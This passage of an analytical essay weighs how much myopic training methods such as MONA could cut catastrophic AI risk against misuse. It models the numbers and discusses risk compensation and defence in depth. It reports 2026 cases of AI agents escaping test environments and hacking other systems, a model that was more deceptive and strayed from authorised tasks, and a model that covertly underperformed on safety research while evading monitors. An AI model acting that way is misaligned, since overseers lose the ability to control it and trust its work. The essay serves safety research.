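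Ngo thinks the size and power of a group matter more for governments than whether a human or an AI leads it. Restricting access to AI might keep it from terrorists who want a biological weapon, but it would do little against a state that already has its own AI, and could leave other people with fewer tools for defence. Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders may not know who is in charge of such a group, and usually would not need to know to oppose it.

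This is a good argument for sharing defences, because a power company under attack needs to get the intruder out of its network whether the intruder is a criminal's agent or an AI acting for itself. It is a less convincing argument about prevention, because some measures work only on the part that Ngo sets aside. Myopic training, for example, can affect an AI's goals but not the militia leader's.

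A single category would also hide cases in which reducing one danger increases the other, as in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's alignment dilemma. Similarly, Barak warns that restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations might prevent some attacks but could also help those organisations gain too much power. A developer who recorded only a fall in the risk from "misaligned coalitions" might not notice that AI-led groups had become rarer while human-led ones had become more dangerous.

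Researchers can keep the distinction without forcing every case into one category by recording separately, for each imagined catastrophe, where the goal came from and who kept the plan going. The militia's attack would then count as a human goal that an AI kept pursuing, and survey respondents could estimate the risk from each combination. None of the surveys so far has done this.

### Evidence from 2026

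Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents had little direct evidence about how highly capable AI would behave. There is much more now, but it supports different conclusions.

In July 2026, Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, wrote that current models showed "bounded misalignment". They might cheat at a task or break obvious rules to finish it, but their failures were related to the task. They mostly did not pretend to do one thing while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. He acknowledged that this could change as models became more capable.

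Later that month, an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios. By December, Reuters reported, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents show that a model can cause harm outside its test without a malicious person asking it to, but they do not by themselves show a long-range motive. An agent might break out to find the answer to its current problem, which would fit Barak's description, or to gain resources for later, and a myopic objective would remove only the second reason.

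In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is evidence that misalignment can get worse from one model to the next. It also shows that a developer can catch some misalignment before release. If it then withholds the model, the public is exposed to neither the model's motives nor its misuse by customers.

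The result that fits Barak's description least well came in November, when OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research to make AI more capable. The company's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

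Here the model only appeared to be doing its best at the task, which is closer to scheming than an over-eager shortcut is. But OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and did not find the exact cause. The model may simply have objected to what it was doing at that moment. If so, it was not planning ahead, and a myopic objective might not have prevented the behaviour.

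These findings make harm from AI motives more plausible than it was in 2020, but the evidence about human use has also become stronger since then. GPT-6 Astra is also one of the two models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. If, for example, the chance of catastrophe from AI motives rose from 5% to 8% and the chance from human use rose from 3% to 4.8%, the total would rise from 8% to 12.8%, but AI motives would still account for about 63% of it. The shares would change only if the evidence raised one risk proportionally more than the other, and no one has surveyed experts on whether it has.

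## How much total risk myopia could remove, and whether its benefit is overstated

If myopic design worked well, left misuse unchanged and became universal, it might remove between a sixth and two fifths of the catastrophic risk from AI. That range comes from a simple model with illustrative inputs, because nobody has measured the real values.

### A model with five inputs

The model uses these numbers:

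- *a* is the share of total risk that comes from AI motives.
- *h* is the share that comes from human use.
- *f* is the fraction of *a* that myopia removes.
- *k* is the factor by which myopia multiplies misuse risk, so 1 means no change.
- *c* is the fraction of dangerous systems that developers build this way.

Whatever is left after *a* and *h* comes from other causes, such as structural risk, and the model assumes that myopia does not affect it. If developers built every dangerous system this way, the risk from AI motives would fall by *fa* and the risk from human use would rise by (*k* − 1)*h*. As long as the risks are small, total risk falls by about

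*c*(*fa* − (*k* − 1)*h*)

This example uses *a* = 0.5, the median total that researchers gave to three misalignment scenarios in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. It uses *h* = 0.25, which lies between their average for misuse alone and their average for misuse and war together. It also assumes that myopia removes four fifths of the risk from AI motives (*f* = 0.8), does not affect misuse (*k* = 1) and is universal (*c* = 1). Total risk then falls by 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe would become 6%.

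The table repeats the calculation with other illustrative inputs, keeping *f* at 0.8. The last column gives the value of *k* at which extra misuse would cancel the whole benefit.

| Case | *a* | *h* | *c* | Fall in total risk if *k* = 1 | *k* at which the benefit vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the risk from AI motives | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 40% | 2.6 |
| The same, with half of systems myopic | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 20% | 2.6 |
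| Only misalignment that needs long-range motives | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1 | 27% | 2.1 |
| Most of the risk from human use | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 16% | 1.27 |

Halving *c* halves the benefit but does not change the break-even value of *k*, because *c* multiplies both the gain and the loss. In the first case, myopia would have to make misuse 2.6 times as likely before it did more harm than good. In the last case, making misuse 27% more likely would be enough. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from people therefore has more reason to worry about side effects on misuse, such as a developer releasing a system it would otherwise have withheld.

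### Misalignment without a long-range motive

The 40% figure is probably too high even if we accept the survey's median, because one of the three misalignment scenarios does not require an AI with long-range plans. In that scenario, AIs pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of what people care about, and a system that tries only to raise today's sales or test scores could have a myopic objective.

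The researchers gave the three scenarios similar probabilities on average, so leaving this one out lowers *a* from 0.5 to about 0.33, and total risk falls by about 27% instead of 40%. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because an overseer who approved actions for their real usefulness instead of a measured result might prevent some of this harm. But the overseer would have to notice the difference, and the scenario is dangerous because what people care about is hard to measure.

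Individual researchers' estimates would give very different answers. For the scenario in which a single hostile superintelligence takes over, the middle half of the estimates ran from 5% to 20%. A researcher who gave 5% to that scenario and 5% to the one about influence-seeking AIs would have an *a* of 0.1, and myopia would remove 8% of total risk. If the researcher gave 20% to each, myopia would remove 32%.

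### How uncertain the other inputs are

There is no good evidence for any particular value of *f*. MONA agents never blocked the camera in the original camera-grid experiment, but this is weak evidence for a value close to 1 because the researchers built the grid to contain one kind of multi-step reward hack. A real system could also cheat within a single step, produce convincing but poor work, or acquire long-range goals after its release. If myopia removed only two fifths of the risk from AI motives, every reduction in the table would be half as large.

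The value of *c* depends on which developers adopt the design, not just how many. If nine of ten companies used it but the tenth built the systems responsible for half the danger, *c* would be 0.5. The most reckless company is probably also the least likely to accept the loss of performance that comes with the design.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) treat that loss as part of a "safety tax", meaning what developers give up to make a system safe. The higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to proceed without the safety measure. In their extreme example, AI with the abilities of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing better would fail because too many people want better systems. They also think the tax is the main weakness of Scientist AI, since private laboratories would fear falling behind, and suggest that publicly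 funded projects might be more willing to accept it.

MONA's tax is unknown. Shah and colleagues note that MONA is unusual among designs that limit optimisation because researchers have tried it on a frontier language model, but they call for more experiments on whether such methods can be competitive. Until developers know the tax, a *c* of 1 is best read as an upper limit.

### When the risks are large

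Adding the risks together is less accurate when they are large. Suppose misaligned AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, misuse has a 20% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the total risk is 44%, rather than the 50% that adding them gives.

If myopia removes four fifths of the misalignment risk, 6% remains. The chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe becomes 0.94 × 0.8 = 0.752, so the total risk falls to 24.8%. Misalignment risk falls by 24 percentage points but total risk by only 19.2, because in a fifth of the cases where myopia prevents a misalignment catastrophe, misuse causes one anyway.

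The gap widens as the risks grow. With a 90% risk from misalignment and an 80% risk from misuse, the total is 98%. Removing four fifths of the misalignment risk lowers it by 72 percentage points, but lowers the total by only 14.4 points, to 83.6%. Someone who thinks misuse is more likely should therefore expect less from any measure that only addresses AI motives.

The two risks are unlikely to be independent, since a world with careless companies and weak governments would probably face more of both. In the extreme case of the 30% and 20% example, misaligned AI could also have caused a catastrophe in every future where misuse causes one. The total risk would then start at 30%, and myopia would reduce it only to 22%. Catastrophes that require both a misaligned AI and a malicious person increase myopia's benefit, because removing either cause prevents them.

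### What the proponents claim

Developers of myopic methods mostly make modest claims. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA is "not a silver bullet" and expect that it may one day be "necessary (but not sufficient)". They recommend combining it with other methods that address single-step reward hacking.

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Hubinger and Xu hope only that myopia will help create "intent aligned" agents, which try to do what their operators want. They state that myopia does not make an agent better at avoiding honest errors. Intent alignment also does not prevent misuse, because an agent that tries to do what a criminal operator wants is intent aligned too.

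*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that, given certain assumptions, the boxed agent is "in the limit, human-level intelligent and unambitious". It does not show that the agent's operator is unambitious.

Shah and colleagues list short planning horizons among several safer designs, along with "satisficers", which accept the first option that is good enough, and "quantilizers", which choose at random from among the better options. All of these belong to their plan for misalignment. Their separate plan for misuse relies on security, access restrictions and monitoring, and does not include myopia.

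None of this supports the stronger claim that a myopic AI is safe. Someone could reach that claim by hearing that a method removes four fifths of misalignment risk and concluding that it makes AI four fifths safer. In the first case in the table, this conclusion would overstate the benefit by a factor of two, since 80% of half the risk is 40%. Where AI motives account for only a fifth of the risk, it would overstate the benefit fivefold.

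Comparisons of safety methods can lead to the same mistake. Dung and Mai rate seven methods against seven ways of failing, such as early deception by the AI and collusion between AI systems. Scientist AI clearly fails on only one, the safety tax. But misuse is not among the seven, so a reader who looked only at the ratings would miss it. Dung and Mai mention it in their discussion of very capable systems, noting that people could misuse even a superintelligent chatbot that had no agency.

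Regulators could also overstate the benefit of myopia. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to make them. It argues that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Neither proposal implies that every other system is harmless. But if a government adopted such a rule and had no separate rule for misuse, a developer could comply by building a short-horizon system that gave an extortionist useful answers.

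### Whether a partial solution is worth having

Myopia is still worthwhile even though it doesn't reduce misuse risk, just as seat belts are worthwhile even though they don't protect pedestrians. A 16% cut in the chance of a permanent catastrophe would be a major achievement for one training method, and few safety measures of any kind could match it.

Dung and Mai give a more precise version of this reply. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power rely on *defence in depth*, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. A single protection with a 1% chance of failing leaves a 1% risk of disaster. Ten protections that each have a 10% chance of failing leave a risk of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if their failures are independent and disaster requires all ten to fail. But if all ten always fail together, the risk is still 10%, the same as with only one of them.

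An unreliable method is still valuable if it fails in different circumstances from the others. Dung and Mai conclude that the cheap methods based on feedback, including the standard one in which people rate a chatbot's answers, share almost all their weaknesses. MONA, which they did not assess, shares one weakness with those methods because it also depends on an overseer who can judge good work. But it can stop a multi-step hack that the overseer would never have detected, so it probably adds some protection.

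However, defence in depth supports myopia only as a defence against misalignment. Suppose a company's monitoring system fails 10% of the time against both a misaligned AI and a malicious user. The company adds a myopic design that fails 20% of the time against misalignment and always fails against misuse. If the failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% for misalignment, down from 10% with monitoring alone, but it is still 0.1 × 1 = 10% for misuse.

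### When credit for safety leads to wider use

A more serious objection is that developers may respond to a safer design by taking more risks. If the remaining risk in the model grows in proportion to deployment, 67% more deployment would cancel a 40% fall in risk, and 19% more would cancel a 16% fall.

*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on how people offset safety improvements with riskier behaviour, shows how far this could go. A company chooses *C*, which represents how capable its AI is and how widely it releases it. *S* represents the amount of safety work, and humanity survives with probability e^(−*C*/*S*). The company values survival at *C* + *v*, where *v* is the value of life without the AI, and values a catastrophe at 0. It therefore maximises

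e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *v*)

The company's best choice is *C* = *S* − *v* when *S* is larger than *v*, and *C* = 0 otherwise. If *v* and *S* are both 1, the company releases nothing and humanity certainly survives. If *S* doubles to 2 and *v* stays at 1, the company chooses *C* = 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. If the safety work doubles again, to 4, the company chooses *C* = 3 and the chance of survival falls to 47%.

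This result depends on the company always gaining from a higher *C*. If nothing above *C* = 1 were worth having, increasing *S* from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. The essay compares this to aviation: if aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash, but once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer. The essay concludes that risk compensation is usually partial, partly because people take time to adjust. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for studying trade-offs between safety and performance, adds that competition often increases risk compensation.

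One reader of the essay replied that developers were not holding back much for safety, so a safety improvement could not make them hold back less. That view was reasonable at the time but is weaker now. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. A method that improved those results could plausibly have led to its release.

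In a related argument about which problems to work on, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) claims that solving visible problems brings an AI's release forward, because company leaders are unlikely to release it while they can see a serious unsolved problem. That leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. One commenter was suspicious of any argument against a real improvement that rests on how badly people might respond to it. Another doubted that visible problems stop anyone, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok's "MechaHitler" episode.

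Dai's argument probably applies less to misuse than to the subtler failures of myopic systems. Company leaders already know that criminals might use AI to build weapons or attack networks. They are less likely to notice that a myopic AI's safety research looks better than it is.

A developer can limit the problem by requiring separate evidence for each danger before a release. Shah and colleagues frame this evidence as *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe. Myopic training could support the case on misalignment, as evidence that the AI was given no incentive to pursue the wrong goal, although they warn that an AI may still behave differently in situations its training did not cover. For misuse, the developer would have to show either that the AI lacks dangerous abilities or that expert testers who tried to misuse it could not get past its safeguards.
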